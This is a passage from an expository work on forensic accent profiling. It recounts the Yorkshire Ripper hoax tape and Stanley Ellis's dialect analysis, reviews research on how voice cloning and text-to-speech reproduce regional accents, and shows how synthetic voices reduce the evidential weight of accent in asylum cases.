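Analysts' methods vary. In *The tell-tale accent* (Köster, Kehrein and colleagues, 2012), German experts tested on telephone conversations used different mixtures of listening, acoustic measurement, audio databases and books on dialects.

An analyst normally begins by listening to the whole recording, ideally without knowing anything about the case. The analyst then transcribes it in phonetic symbols and picks out the sounds, words and grammar that vary by region. They look these up in dialect surveys, rule out the areas where people don't talk that way, and compare the recording with speakers from the remaining areas. In the report, the analyst should name a region, state how confident they are, and mention anything that could make the region wrong, such as years the speaker spent elsewhere or a faked accent.

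Much of accent profiling is still manual work. Kehrein and de Jong-Lendle describe a German system, REDE, that links dialect data to maps and helps analysts examine recordings. But Brown (2017), in *Considering Accent Recognition Technology for Forensic Applications*, found no suitable software for profiling itself. The error rates in earlier tests of dialect software also suggest that a phonetician would still have to check the result.

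### The voice on the tape

Between March 1978 and June 1979, a man calling himself Jack the Ripper sent three letters and a cassette boasting of murders in northern England. The cassette and two of the letters went to George Oldfield, the detective leading the inquiry. French, Harrison and Windsor Lewis report in *R v John Samuel Humble* that the letters came from Sunderland, about 120 kilometres north-east of the main area of the killings.

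The police took the tape to Stanley Ellis, a dialectologist at Leeds University who had spent years travelling around England studying its dialects. En clair's *The Yorkshire Ripper, part 3 of 5* (2019), an episode of a podcast on forensic linguistics, quotes his account at length. The police told him nothing about the background. He heard a mainly north-eastern accent, but not one from Tyneside (the area around Newcastle) or North Yorkshire, and thought Sunderland was the most likely source. The police told him about the Sunderland postmarks only afterwards, so the accent and the postmarks were independent evidence for the same place.

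Ellis suggested playing the tape to people around Sunderland, who would notice small differences between local accents. The police withdrew the tape instead, but the story leaked. On 26 June 1979 they played it to the press and public with the pauses cut out. The BBC took a copy to Jack Windsor Lewis, a phonetician who also taught at Leeds. He thought the man was speaking naturally, because the accent was very hard to imitate. He was right about this speaker, although the experiments described earlier suggest that listeners can't always tell when someone is faking an accent.

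That summer Ellis went to Sunderland with two tape recorders, one to play the message and one to record the people who heard it. He and a young constable spent the day in pubs and clubs, where people talked more naturally than in a police station. Ellis was more interested in how they spoke than in their opinions of the voice. In Southwick, people quickly said the man wasn't one of theirs, but Ellis realised that nobody wants a serial killer to come from their village. In Castletown he met a retired man who sounded much like the voice on the tape in his sounds, melody and rhythm. The similarities faded as Ellis went further north, and at Boldon Colliery he began to hear Tyneside speech.

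Ellis compared the tape with these recordings and with the national dialect survey. From the first word, "I", he ruled out North Yorkshire and Tyneside. In North Yorkshire the vowel is close to a long, steady "ah", whereas the man on the tape glided from "ah" towards "ee". The speaker's vowels in "house", "down" and "about" fitted Sunderland. Ellis drew a line on the map where each feature stopped, and the lines enclosed a small area. He told the police that the speaker had grown up in Southwick or Castletown, but might no longer live there.

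### Why the police believed the tape

*The Yorkshire Ripper Case* (Byford, 1981), an official review of the investigation, explains why the police thought the letters contained details that only the murderer could know. The writer said he had murdered Joan Harrison in Preston, and the police thought no newspaper had linked her death to the other murders. Saliva from an envelope showed that he had the same blood type as Harrison's attacker, which only 6% of men share. He had also threatened to kill an older woman, perhaps in Manchester, and a 41-year-old woman died there two months later.

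An expert examination of the tape also helped link the speaker to the murders. It suggested that he had a gap between his teeth, and the police already suspected that the killer had one because of a possible bite mark on one of the victims. Ellis's accent analysis did not support this link, because it concerned where the speaker grew up and would be equally accurate whether or not he was a hoaxer.

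Ellis and Windsor Lewis soon concluded that the speaker was probably a hoaxer. They reasoned that a relative, friend or colleague should have identified such a distinctive voice by then. This suspicion is reasonable but not strong proof, since a murderer's family can also stay silent. In his September 1979 report, Ellis urged the police to keep the search for the speaker separate from the search for the killer.

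Dave Zackrisson, a detective inspector in the north-east, had a better argument. He checked old newspapers and found that any diligent reader could have collected the supposedly secret facts, including the link to Preston. He also noticed that the first two letters didn't mention Yvonne Pearson, who had died in January 1978. The police didn't find her body until 26 March, after both letters had arrived. The murderer could have proved himself by mentioning a body nobody else knew about, but this writer claimed Pearson only in his third letter, a year after the police had found her.

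Zackrisson's superiors accepted his analysis. Their posters said the man on the tape "claims to be" the killer, while the posters in West Yorkshire said he was "believed to be the killer". The West Yorkshire command discussed the analysis with Zackrisson's force several times but didn't change its mind. It also expected the linguists to keep their doubts to themselves, according to En clair's *The Yorkshire Ripper, part 4 of 5* (2019).

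### Clearing suspects by accent

On 13 September 1979 the West Yorkshire force sent every police force in the country a list of grounds for eliminating a suspect, any one of which was enough. One was the lack of a north-eastern, or "Geordie", accent. The label was careless even as a description of the speaker, because Ellis had told the police that the man wasn't a Geordie, a word Ellis used only for people from Tyneside.

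The more serious mistake was to treat evidence about who made the tape as evidence about who committed the murders. A Yorkshire accent was a good reason to think that a man hadn't made the tape, but it was a reason to think he wasn't the murderer only to the extent that the tape was likely to have come from the murderer.

The likelihood ratio shows how much difference this makes. Call the probability that the murderer made the tape p, and the share of innocent men in the inquiry who had Yorkshire accents q. If the murderer made the tape, he didn't have a Yorkshire accent. If he didn't make it, assume he was as likely to have one as any other man in the inquiry. The probability that the murderer had a Yorkshire accent is then (1 − p) × q, and the ratio is

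(1 − p) × q / q = 1 − p

In late 1980, senior detectives still said they were 99% sure the tape was genuine. At that level of confidence, officers should have divided a Yorkshireman's odds of being the killer by 100. If they had thought a hoax as likely as not, they should only have halved those odds. Eliminating him reduces his odds to zero, which makes sense only if the tape is certain to be genuine.

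Other evidence against a suspect could have outweighed even a 100-fold reduction. Peter Sutcliffe, a Bradford lorry driver with a Yorkshire accent, worked for one of the firms that might have paid out a new £5 note found in a victim's handbag. The police had also recorded his cars in the red-light districts of Bradford, Leeds and Manchester. On 29 July 1979 two detectives interviewed him and reported their suspicions. A superintendent eliminated him because his handwriting didn't match the letters, which was the same mistake as eliminating suspects by their accent.

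Sutcliffe's accent was never the official reason for clearing him. On 25 September 1979 a senior detective ruled that officers could not eliminate anyone on accent alone, and the police cleared Sutcliffe again that autumn because of his handwriting and his wife's alibi. But Byford found that the tape had led officers to expect a north-easterner and to take less interest in anyone else, which may explain why some accepted Sutcliffe's stories so easily. Even a friend who suspected him felt reassured because he wasn't from the north-east.

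In October 1979 the police launched a publicity campaign costing about £1 million, and within a month they had more than 17,000 suspects. Ellis had named both Castletown and Southwick. The police seem to have questioned everyone in Castletown, but they ignored Southwick. They also kept bringing Ellis recordings of men from all over the north-east, most of whom he could quickly rule out as the speaker on the tape.

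Windsor Lewis made his doubts public in the *Yorkshire Post* on 3 December 1980. A month later, two Sheffield officers arrested Sutcliffe in a car with stolen number plates, and he confessed. He had killed three women and severely injured two others since the tape arrived. The tape was one reason he stayed free. The police also had an enormous backlog and often didn't know about earlier interviews. The Home Secretary told Parliament in January 1982 that the police had given "excessive credence" to the letters and tape, according to Hansard.

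### Finding the hoaxer

In 2005 West Yorkshire Police reopened the hoax case and recovered DNA from the seal of an envelope. It matched John Humble, a Sunderland man who had given a sample after a minor offence in 2001. En clair's *The Yorkshire Ripper, part 5 of 5* (2019) explains that the DNA showed that Humble had licked the envelope, but not that he had spoken on the tape, so the police asked Peter French and Philip Harrison to compare the voices. French and Harrison found several important similarities, though they had only a poor copy of the tape. Humble confessed within hours.

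A retired Home Office scientist then supplied the original cassette, and French recorded Humble reading the old message aloud. Humble was by then 26 years older and had smoked and drunk heavily, which made the comparison harder. The defence hired Windsor Lewis, who made his own recording of Humble in prison and found no convincing evidence that he was innocent. In March 2006 Humble admitted his guilt and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

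The police had missed an earlier chance to identify Humble. In September 1979 he telephoned Sunderland police to say that the tape was a fake, and an officer recorded part of the call. A Home Office laboratory reportedly decided that his voice didn't match the one on the tape.

When he sent the tape, Humble lived about a mile south of the River Wear, less than two miles from both Castletown and Southwick on the north bank. Placing him that closely from a short recording was remarkable, but officers could have questioned everyone in both villages without finding him. Ellis may not have had the recordings he needed to rule out the south bank, since the places named in accounts of his trip are all north of the river. His closest match was also a single retired man, while Humble was 23. The evidence supported a profile of "Sunderland, probably the western side" better than a choice between two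 villages.

The comparison also uses Humble's address in 1979, whereas an accent reflects where someone grew up. This probably makes little difference for a man who had stayed in the same city, but it could matter a great deal for someone who had moved.

### Other evidence about expert profilers

Foulkes and colleagues were also right about Charles Stopford, the false English lord, but his sister identified him from a photograph. Police found Humble through DNA, not his accent. Both cases show that experts can place a speaker correctly, but not that a profile helps police find someone. In the Ripper inquiry, the profile sent police to the wrong part of the country.

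Köster and colleagues' test is better evidence of accuracy, because it included the experts' mistakes. The experts did well as a group and very rarely confused regional accents severely. They seem to have done better than the British phoneticians who sorted Nigerian accents in Gombe's experiment, perhaps because they were judging accents of their own language and could consult research on German dialects. However, the recordings contained regionally marked speech, and a cautious blackmailer might speak closer to Standard German.

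The experts' error rates were unrelated to the time they spent, their methods, or how difficult they found the task. Köster and colleagues suggest that success depends mostly on an individual's innate or trained skill. The group may have been too small to reveal a modest effect of method. Still, a detective shouldn't assume that an expert who worked for days, or found the accent easy, is more likely to be right. The expert's record on speakers of known origin would be a better guide.

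### The cases nobody publishes

Case reports can't provide such a record. At the yearly rate given earlier, French's laboratory would have handled between 150 and 600 profiling cases in thirty years, and only a few are well known. A laboratory that was wrong in half of 300 cases would still have 150 successes to report. Often nobody learns whether a profile was right because the police never find the speaker, and a wrong profile may be part of the reason.

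The Humble case is less affected by this problem than most. Ellis published his account, *The Yorkshire Ripper enquiry*, in 1994, before the hoaxer was identified, so he couldn't have chosen the case knowing that he had been right. But it is only one case, and it involved a broad accent and an unusually experienced dialectologist.

Vague profiles make it even harder to count successes. "Northern England" would also have been correct for Humble, but much less useful than "Sunderland". To measure accuracy, a laboratory would have to record every profile before learning the outcome, with the size of the area named and the confidence stated, and then publish the failures and unresolved cases along with the successes.

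## Experiments on how well synthetic voices reproduce accents

John Humble recorded his hoax tape in his own accent, so Ellis's profile described the man who made it. A hoaxer today could use a synthetic voice, and what a phonetician could infer from it would depend on the kind of software, because voice conversion, text-to-speech and systems built for particular dialects get their accents from different sources.

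### Where a synthetic accent comes from

Voice conversion needs speech from a real person, called the source speaker, and keeps much of that person's pronunciation. The research system SPARC represents the source recording as movements of the vocal tract and combines them with a compact numerical description of the voice the user wants. People with different accents move their tongues and lips differently, so a system like this should keep the source speaker's accent.

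A text-to-speech model learns from recordings how to turn text into speech, so nobody has to say the words. It takes the voice, and some of the accent, from a short sample that the user usually supplies. A few seconds of speech contain only some of the sounds that distinguish an accent. For the rest, the model presumably uses the pronunciations most common in its training data, which in English are likely to be American or southern British.

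*OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a free system of this kind from the Chinese company Xiaomi that covers more than 600 languages. If the user has no sample, OmniVoice can build a voice from a description that includes sex, age, pitch, and accent or dialect. Other developers train a model mainly on recordings from particular regions and label each recording with its dialect, so that the user can ask for a dialect by name.

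A cloned voice can also keep the sample's accent when it speaks another language. For example, a French speaker's cloned voice tends to speak English with a French accent. This is a nuisance in film dubbing, and several teams have tried to remove it. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) has one synthetic voice speak both languages, estimates from the difference what the accent contributes, and subtracts it. *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) guides the model with two samples, the original and a version that sounds like a native speaker of the new language. With 20 French speakers, this method removed 73% of the French that language identification software had detected in the English, though the results resembled the original voices slightly less.

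Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, also neutralise a speaker's accent while largely keeping the voice. *Training-free L2-Accented Speech Generation* (2026) instead adds a Spanish or Indian accent to English speech without training on accented recordings. A foreign accent in a synthetic voice may therefore come from the person in the sample, but the user may just as well have chosen it, and the absence of one says little about where that person is from.

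### Clones of four English accents

At IAFPA's 2026 conference, Ben Gibb-Reid, Jessica Wormald and Vincent Hughes of the University of York presented a comparison of voice conversion and text-to-speech. They recorded short monologues by 16 people with southern standard British, Yorkshire, Scottish or Hong Kong accents. They then cloned each voice with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using two to six minutes of speech per person. They typed in a transcript for text-to-speech, and used recordings of one Yorkshireman, who was not among the 16, as the source for every voice conversion.

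The researchers also examined the r sound and the vowels. The real Scottish and Hong Kong speakers pronounced some of the r's in words like "park", but they never added an r where the spelling has none, as many people in England do when they say "lawr and order" for "law and order". Their converted voices pronounced the r in words like "park" less often and often added the extra r. Text-to-speech came closer to the real speakers, but it also added the extra r.

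The vowels of the converted voices closely matched the Yorkshireman's. Southern speakers use different vowels in "trap" and "bath", while Yorkshire speakers use the same one. When the Yorkshireman's speech came out in a southerner's voice, the two words had the same vowel. Text-to-speech kept the southerners' vowels slightly apart, but it also separated them in the clones of Yorkshire speakers. It did the same with "foot" and "strut". Y-ACCDIST relies on distances between vowels like these, so it would probably place the Yorkshire clones further south than the people they imitate.

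Overall, text-to-speech shifted the accents of speakers from outside the south of England towards a standard variety, either southern British or American. A clone of a Yorkshire speaker's voice might therefore sound a little like a Yorkshire speaker who had moved to London.

This exploratory study covered only a few speakers per accent, one source speaker and one company. The result for conversion is still fairly convincing, because the method gives good reason to expect it and because the source speaker's vowels appeared in the voices of people with quite different accents. The direction in which text-to-speech drifts probably depends on each company's training data, so another system might drift in a different direction, or less.

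### Whether the wrong accent spoils an impersonation

If a converted voice keeps the source speaker's accent, an impersonator from the wrong region should be less convincing. In another study presented at the IAFPA conference, Hope McVean of Lancaster University tested this with 212 listeners. She used ElevenLabs to convert speech between people from West Yorkshire and speakers of standard southern British English, and between people within each group. Some pairs had similar voice quality (the long-term character of a voice, such as how breathy or creaky it is) and others did not. McVean chose the similar cross-dialect pairs first with speaker recognition software and then by ear.

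The listeners got to know a reference speaker and then judged whether a second recording, real or converted, came from the same person. They were more likely to say yes when the dialect was the same, and also when the voice quality was similar, even if the dialect was different.

The wrong accent makes an impersonation less convincing, but a good match in voice quality can partly make up for it. A witness who says that a caller sounded exactly like a particular man from Leeds may be reacting mostly to voice quality, so police shouldn't assume that the caller also had a Leeds accent.

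### Scottish and Australian listeners

Listeners who know an accent well should be the best judges of an imitation. For *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) recorded a man and a woman from Scotland and a man and a woman from Australia, and had listeners from the same region compare each real recording with a synthetic version of the same sentence. They tested two text-to-speech systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT, using one recording of the speaker as a sample. They also tested SPARC, which rebuilt the real recording using a description of the speaker's voice taken from another sentence. After excluding people who seemed to have misunderstood the task, they had 47 listeners, about 12 for each voice.

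The table gives average ratings for accent similarity. Such ratings normally run from 1 to 5, and a higher number means the accent is closer to the real speaker's.

| Speaker | F5-TTS (text-to-speech) | MaskGCT (text-to-speech) | SPARC (voice conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish woman | 1.98 | 2.54 | 3.91 |
| Scottish man | 2.06 | 2.48 | 3.57 |
| Australian woman | 3.14 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Australian man | 2.81 | 3.16 | 3.10 |

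Both text-to-speech systems reproduced the Scottish accents poorly and the Australian accents better. When a system produces an accent that differs from the sample, engineers call it "accent hallucination". SPARC kept the Scottish accents much better because it converted the Scots' own recordings. This result confirms that conversion passes on whatever accent the source speaker has.

SPARC's score for the Australian woman looks like an exception, probably because of her voice and not her accent. Listeners gave SPARC only 1.14 for similarity to her voice, and people seem to find it hard to judge accent and voice separately. Across all the recordings, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.71, although the researchers had asked listeners to rate them separately. Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) found a similarly close link in *CodecMOS-Accent*, where 25 listeners rated 24 systems imitating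 speakers with ten English accents.

The listeners also marked the parts of words where they heard a difference in accent. For the Scottish woman, they marked about 24% of the roughly syllable-sized pieces in the text-to-speech versions and 17% in SPARC's. Since SPARC should have preserved her accent almost completely, many of the marks probably reflect odd-sounding audio or guesswork. Listeners often disagreed about which syllables were wrong. To show a court that a clone had the wrong accent, a phonetician would need to point to particular sounds and measure them, as the York researchers did.

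Four speakers are too few to represent two countries, and both text-to-speech systems are research models released before the newest commercial ones. However, the poor Scottish scores are consistent with the York results, which came from a commercial service.

### Clones of accented Mandarin

Voice cloning also seems to weaken accents in Chinese. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents. They gave three commercial systems, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice, about 20 seconds of each person's speech and had each system read sentences that the person had also spoken. Of the 138 native Mandarin speakers who took the listening test, the researchers kept 67, excluding, among others, anyone from the same broad dialect region as the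 accented speakers.

Listeners rated how much each clone sounded like the original speaker. With AnyVoice and MiniMax, the odds of a higher rating were more than three times as high for clones of standard speakers as for clones of accented speakers. ElevenLabs clones got lower ratings overall, with no reliable difference between the two groups. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the real recordings, and the improvement was greater for accented speakers.

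Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems shift accented speech towards the standard, which makes it clearer but less like the speaker. This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment rated accent itself. Also, the accented recordings came from a collection of conversations and the standard ones from a collection made for speech synthesis, so the accented speakers may have been harder to clone, and may have gained more in clarity, for reasons unrelated to accent. Listeners from the excluded dialect region might have given a better answer, since they would know which features of the accent to expect.

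The researchers also measured the distance between each clone and its original with five programs of the kind used in speaker recognition. After allowing for variation among each person's real recordings, they found that the accented speakers' clones were no further from their originals than the standard speakers' were. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against using such programs to measure whether a clone has kept its accent.

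### What users said about their cloned accents

People who grew up with an accent notice when software gets it wrong. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, on American, British, Australian, Indian and African English. They began with the ready-made voices the services sell under these labels. In an online survey, 250 people listened to voices labelled with their own accent and said which of the five accents they heard.

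| Label on the voice | Speechify: listeners who agreed | ElevenLabs: listeners who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners who disagreed with a label mostly heard an American or British accent instead. A person who picked a voice labelled "Indian" to mislead the police could have sounded American. The labels are also far too broad for forensic purposes, since "African" covers voices from Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania.

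Clones of particular people did better. In a second survey of 250 people, listeners rated how well each clone's accent matched the recording it was made from. ElevenLabs clones averaged 78.5% and Speechify clones 69%.

The researchers then cloned the voices of 26 people from one-minute recordings and interviewed them. Eight said that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. Six thought that ElevenLabs had exaggerated theirs. But eight said that their ElevenLabs clone was indistinguishable from their own recording, and one suspected that the researchers had played the recording back. Because the participants were judging their own voices, this is strong evidence that some clones were already very good.

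Michel and colleagues did the interviews between August and October 2024, and the services have since changed their models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But Gibb-Reid, Wormald and Hughes found in 2026 that ElevenLabs clones still drifted towards standard accents, which is much the same problem described by the speakers who complained of a neutralised accent.

### Habibi and the Arabic dialects

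Most LADO disputes concern languages other than English, and some developers now build systems specifically for regional speech. *Habibi* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free text-to-speech system for Arabic dialects. The researchers started with F5-TTS, a model already trained on about 95,000 hours of Chinese and English. They trained it first on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that all Arab countries share, and then on dialect recordings labelled by region. Training on the standard variety first worked better than going straight to the dialects, even when the researchers doubled the dialect training.

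Arabic spelling makes accents harder to reproduce because it normally omits short vowels and doesn't show whether a word like *madrase* ends in -e, as in Aleppo, or in -a. The model has to learn these pronunciations from recordings or pick them up from the sample. The sample clearly helps. When the researchers removed it, the error rate of speech recognition software on the Emirati output rose from about 5% to 11%, and it also rose for the other six varieties.

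For each variety, 10 to 20 paid native speakers rated how accurate the pronunciation was and compared Habibi with ElevenLabs' third-generation model. The table shows these ratings next to the amount of speech available to train Habibi.

| Variety | Hours of training speech | Habibi's rating | ElevenLabs' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 921.5 | 4.24 | 4.12 |
| Saudi | 249.3 | 3.58 | 3.70 |
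| Emirati | 112.4 | 4.06 | 4.01 |
| Moroccan | 81.7 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| Algerian | 72.9 | 3.90 | 3.79 |
| Iraqi | 70.7 | 4.21 | 3.97 |
| Egyptian | 62.2 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Omani | 20.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Tunisian | 19.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Libyan | 14.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Levantine | 8.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Sudanese | 4.2 | not tested | not tested |

Both systems scored well, and the free one was about as good as the commercial one. The number of hours doesn't predict the ratings, as the Iraqi and Saudi rows show. The raters didn't score any real recordings, so we can't tell how far 4.21 falls below the score a real Iraqi speaker would get. The comparison also used only one sample voice for each variety, except Saudi Arabic, which had three.

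The ratings don't show whether either system could fool an analyst in an asylum case. A listener may accept a voice as Iraqi without knowing whether it comes from Mosul or Baghdad, and the training labels don't distinguish the two either. The data for Syrians are especially limited. Habibi has one label for the whole Levant, and 4.9 of its 8.3 Levantine hours come from a collection called Jordan-Audio. A model trained this way is unlikely to have learned that people in Aleppo say *madrase* but *hadiqa*. A voice sample from someone in Aleppo might supply part of this pattern, though nobody appears to have tested this.

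### Chinese dialects from a few hours of speech

In *DiaMoE-TTS*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) investigated how little speech a system needs to learn a new dialect. Their system reads a phonetic transcription of how speakers of the dialect say each word, instead of ordinary Chinese characters, which people pronounce differently in different places. The researchers first trained it on about 700 hours of Mandarin and 400 hours of various dialects. They then froze most of the model and trained small additional components on about three hours of speech in a new variety, which they expanded by altering the pitch and speed of the recordings.

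Listeners gave the system's synthetic speech average scores of 3.04 and 2.84 for two styles of Peking Opera recitation, but only 1.75 for the dialect of Nanjing. The system was well behind commercial ones even for dialects with much more data. For the dialect of Chengdu, it scored 2.22, against an average of 4.05 for three commercial systems, and speech recognition software transcribed 37% of its output incorrectly, against 7% of theirs.

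Three hours was therefore enough to produce something recognisable in some cases, but not a convincing speaker of Nanjing dialect. The phonetic transcription mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced it with the standard romanised spelling of Mandarin, listeners' scores for four dialects fell to between 1.0 and 1.3. Using this method for a little-studied variety of Kurmanji would first require knowing how people in that place pronounce every word, and language analysts often lack that knowledge.

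Newer work makes up for the shortage of recordings by training on synthetic speech. *DialectS2S* (Shu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers spoken questions aloud in the same dialect. A language model rewrote existing Mandarin dialogues in Sichuanese, Cantonese and the Tianjin dialect, and a text-to-speech system read them out, using 100 real recordings per dialect as samples for the questions. After this training, the system answered in the right dialect between 91% and 96% of the time, according to language identification software. Six earlier open models mostly answered in Mandarin, and none answered Tianjin questions in that dialect more than 2% of the time.

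No listeners checked the accents in this test, and software that can tell Sichuanese from Mandarin may still accept a Sichuanese accent that a local would find odd. But the system produces the dialect's words, grammar and pronunciation together in conversation, whereas someone using ordinary text-to-speech has to write the dialect text first.

### Automatic scores that miss the accent

Developers often track progress with automatic scores instead of listeners' judgments, and those scores can fail to measure accent at all. The NADI 2026 competition had a speech synthesis task as well as dialect recognition. Sullivan and colleagues gave entrants sentences in the dialects of ten countries, including Sudan, Yemen and Jordan, and asked for speech with the pronunciation, rhythm and melody of each dialect.

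Only one team, KAND CA, entered. Its system, a version of OmniVoice, cloned a reference speaker for each dialect. The team had no suitable Emirati or Jordanian reference, so it used a Saudi and a Palestinian one. The organisers compared the entry with a baseline that read every sentence in the same voice, with no instructions about dialect. On average, the baseline did better on all five automatic scores.

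When the organisers listened to the baseline, they heard nearly the same accent for every country, close to Standard Arabic. The scores had not penalised this. Two of the programs that rate naturalness had barely distinguished between the countries, which makes sense if they measure only how clean and fluent speech is. The error rates came from speech recognition software set to Standard Arabic, which presumably makes fewer errors on a standard accent than on a real regional one. For Morocco, KAND CA's entry got its best score on one measure of naturalness, but the software got 55% of its words wrong, compared with 27% of the baseline's.

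Either a strong Moroccan accent or garbled speech might explain that result. There is no way to tell which without human listeners, and the organisers say the task needs them. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic measures were poor substitutes for listeners. None of the seven measures they tried had a correlation above 0.22 with the syllables that Scottish and Australian listeners had marked as wrong.

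A synthetic voice can score high for naturalness and intelligibility while speaking every dialect in the same accent, so a company's claim to support a dialect needs careful reading.

### Languages that synthesis covers badly

Synthetic voices are weakest for many of the languages that asylum offices deal with. Pashto has between 60 and 80 million speakers, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, so an asylum office may have to decide in which of the two countries a speaker grew up. In *PashtoTTS-Bench*, Rahman (2026) could confirm only two commercial Pashto voices, both from Microsoft and both labelled as Afghan. He also tested OmniVoice, which did best when it chose its own voice, but even in that setting speech recognition software misheard about a quarter of its words.

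Rahman warns that a system may accept Pashto text but speak Urdu or Dari. Language identification software suggested that this hadn't happened in his test, though one widely used program didn't label any of the Pashto audio as Pashto. No native speakers have yet rated the voices, so nobody knows whether they sound natural or like speakers from Kandahar or Peshawar.

OmniVoice's long list of languages can also be misleading, because its developers had little speech in some of them. Their 581,000 hours of recordings included about 3,850 hours of Norwegian, but only 12.8 of Amharic, 9.6 of Algerian Arabic and 10.9 of North Mesopotamian Arabic, spoken in northern Iraq and parts of Syria. Zhu and colleagues compensated by repeating the recordings of languages with little data during training. Under their formula, 10.9 hours of speech could count at most nine times, which would give it the weight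 of about 100 hours without adding any new speakers.

Other languages have similar gaps. In *Tibetan-TTS*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first Tibetan system built on a large speech model, but leave a version for several dialects to future work. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes mostly small Wolof systems, one trained on 40 hours of unpublished recordings. In *OpenBibleTTS*, Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) released data and models for 37 neglected languages, using Bible readings, and they note that recent improvements in synthesis remain uneven. Habibi has no Yemeni data. There appears to be no published test of synthetic speech in the regional accents of Kurmanji or Somali.

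An impostor would therefore find it much easier today to get a convincing Egyptian or Cantonese voice than one from a particular Kurdish town. This could change quickly. The Senegalese survey mentions intelligible synthetic speech from only 25 minutes of recordings, and DialectS2S shows that developers can generate much of their training material. But intelligible speech is easier to produce than the right local accent, and a model trained on generated recordings can only learn from them the accent that the system generating them already had.

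### Profiling a synthetic voice

If a caller speaks into voice conversion software, a profile of the recording will largely describe the caller. Had Humble disguised his tape this way, Ellis would probably still have heard a Sunderland accent. Similarly, if a converted voice sounds like a well-known Scotsman but has Yorkshire vowels, that suggests the speaker is someone else, possibly from Yorkshire.

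This works only if the person behind the call supplied the speech. He could ask a friend to read the message, or use a recording of a stranger or the output of a text-to-speech program. He could also imitate an accent while speaking, and the Lancaster experiment with actors suggests that listeners might not notice. The evidence that conversion keeps the source speaker's accent comes mainly from ElevenLabs and SPARC. Some other systems change accents on purpose, though AccentCanvas rarely produced the accent its users requested.

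With text-to-speech, the accent is at best that of the person whose voice the operator sampled, and the model may have altered it. That person may have nothing to do with the call, so searching their home town could waste police time. An accent close to standard southern British or American is especially hard to interpret, because clones of people from many places drift toward those accents.

The words in synthetic speech are separate evidence from the pronunciation. If an Egyptian types *mish*, a Syrian voice will say *mish*, so the writer's vocabulary and grammar may point to his own region even when the pronunciation doesn't. This clue is disappearing too, because language models can now rewrite a text in a chosen dialect. How well they do this matters a lot here, but the only judge of the dialect text in the DialectS2S test was another language model.

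The phonetician usually won't know which technique, if any, someone used. The results from York suggest looking for accent features that don't belong together, such as a Scottish r in "park" and an inserted r in "law and order". But a Scot who has lived in London for twenty years might also talk like that, as might a voice clone of a Scot who has never left Glasgow.

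## How the possibility of synthesis changes the weight of accent evidence

In the worked example about asylum claims, a cluster of features found in 80% of people from the claimed region and 1% of other claimants gave a likelihood ratio of 80. The ratio is lower, sometimes much lower, if the other claimants include people who use a synthetic voice to imitate the accent.

### Adding synthetic speech to the ratio

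Call s the chance that a false claimant, meaning someone from elsewhere who makes this claim, uses a synthetic voice with the region's accent. The remaining false claimants, a share of 1 − s, talk naturally. The probability that a false claimant has the features is then

(1 − s) × P(features | natural speech) + s × P(features | synthetic speech)

The likelihood ratio is 0.80 divided by this sum.

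Suppose s is 5% and the software reproduces the accent as well as a native speaker would, so that 80% of the synthetic voices have the features. Of 1,000 false claimants, 50 use software, and 40 of those have the features. The other 950 talk naturally, and 1% of them, or 9.5 on average, have the features. In total, 49.5 in 1,000 have the features, so the ratio is 0.80 / 0.0495, or about 16. The ratio would fall to half the original 80 if only about 1.3% of false claimants used software.

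The table gives the ratio for accent evidence of three strengths, again with clones as good as natives.

| False claimants who use software | 40% of other natural speakers have the features | 1% have them | 0.1% have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 80 | 800 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 45 | 89 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 16 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 5 | 5 |

Synthesis hardly changes the weight of weak evidence, such as features that people on both sides of a border share. Strong evidence loses most of its weight, because the denominator of the likelihood ratio includes outsiders who use cloning software, however rare the features are among natural speakers. If the clones reproduce all the features, the ratio can't exceed 1/s, where s is the proportion of outsiders who use the software. When s is 5%, the limit is 20. Additional regional features make it less likely that an outsider speaking naturally has them all by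 chance, but they don't raise the limit, because a good clone has them all.

Forensic scientists met the same problem with DNA. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) explains that a reported match can arise because two people share a profile or because the laboratory made a mistake. Suppose the starting odds that a suspect is the source of the DNA are 1 to 1,000, and only one person in a billion shares the profile. A match would raise the odds to a million to one if laboratories never made mistakes, but only to ten to one if they wrongly reported a match once in 10,000 comparisons. The slides *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* also consider tampering, which is a closer parallel than laboratory error because a person who picks a synthetic voice is aiming for a particular result.

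Thompson and colleagues also warn against reading a 1% error rate as a 99% chance that a reported match is right. Similarly, an s of 5% is not the chance that a particular recording is fake. Among the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, 200 came from the region and 800 did not. With s at 5%, about 200 applicants would have the features, of whom 160 would be genuine, 32 would be false claimants using software and 8 would be false claimants talking naturally. So 80% of those who sounded right would be telling the truth, down from 95%, and 16% would be using software.

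### What the figures assume

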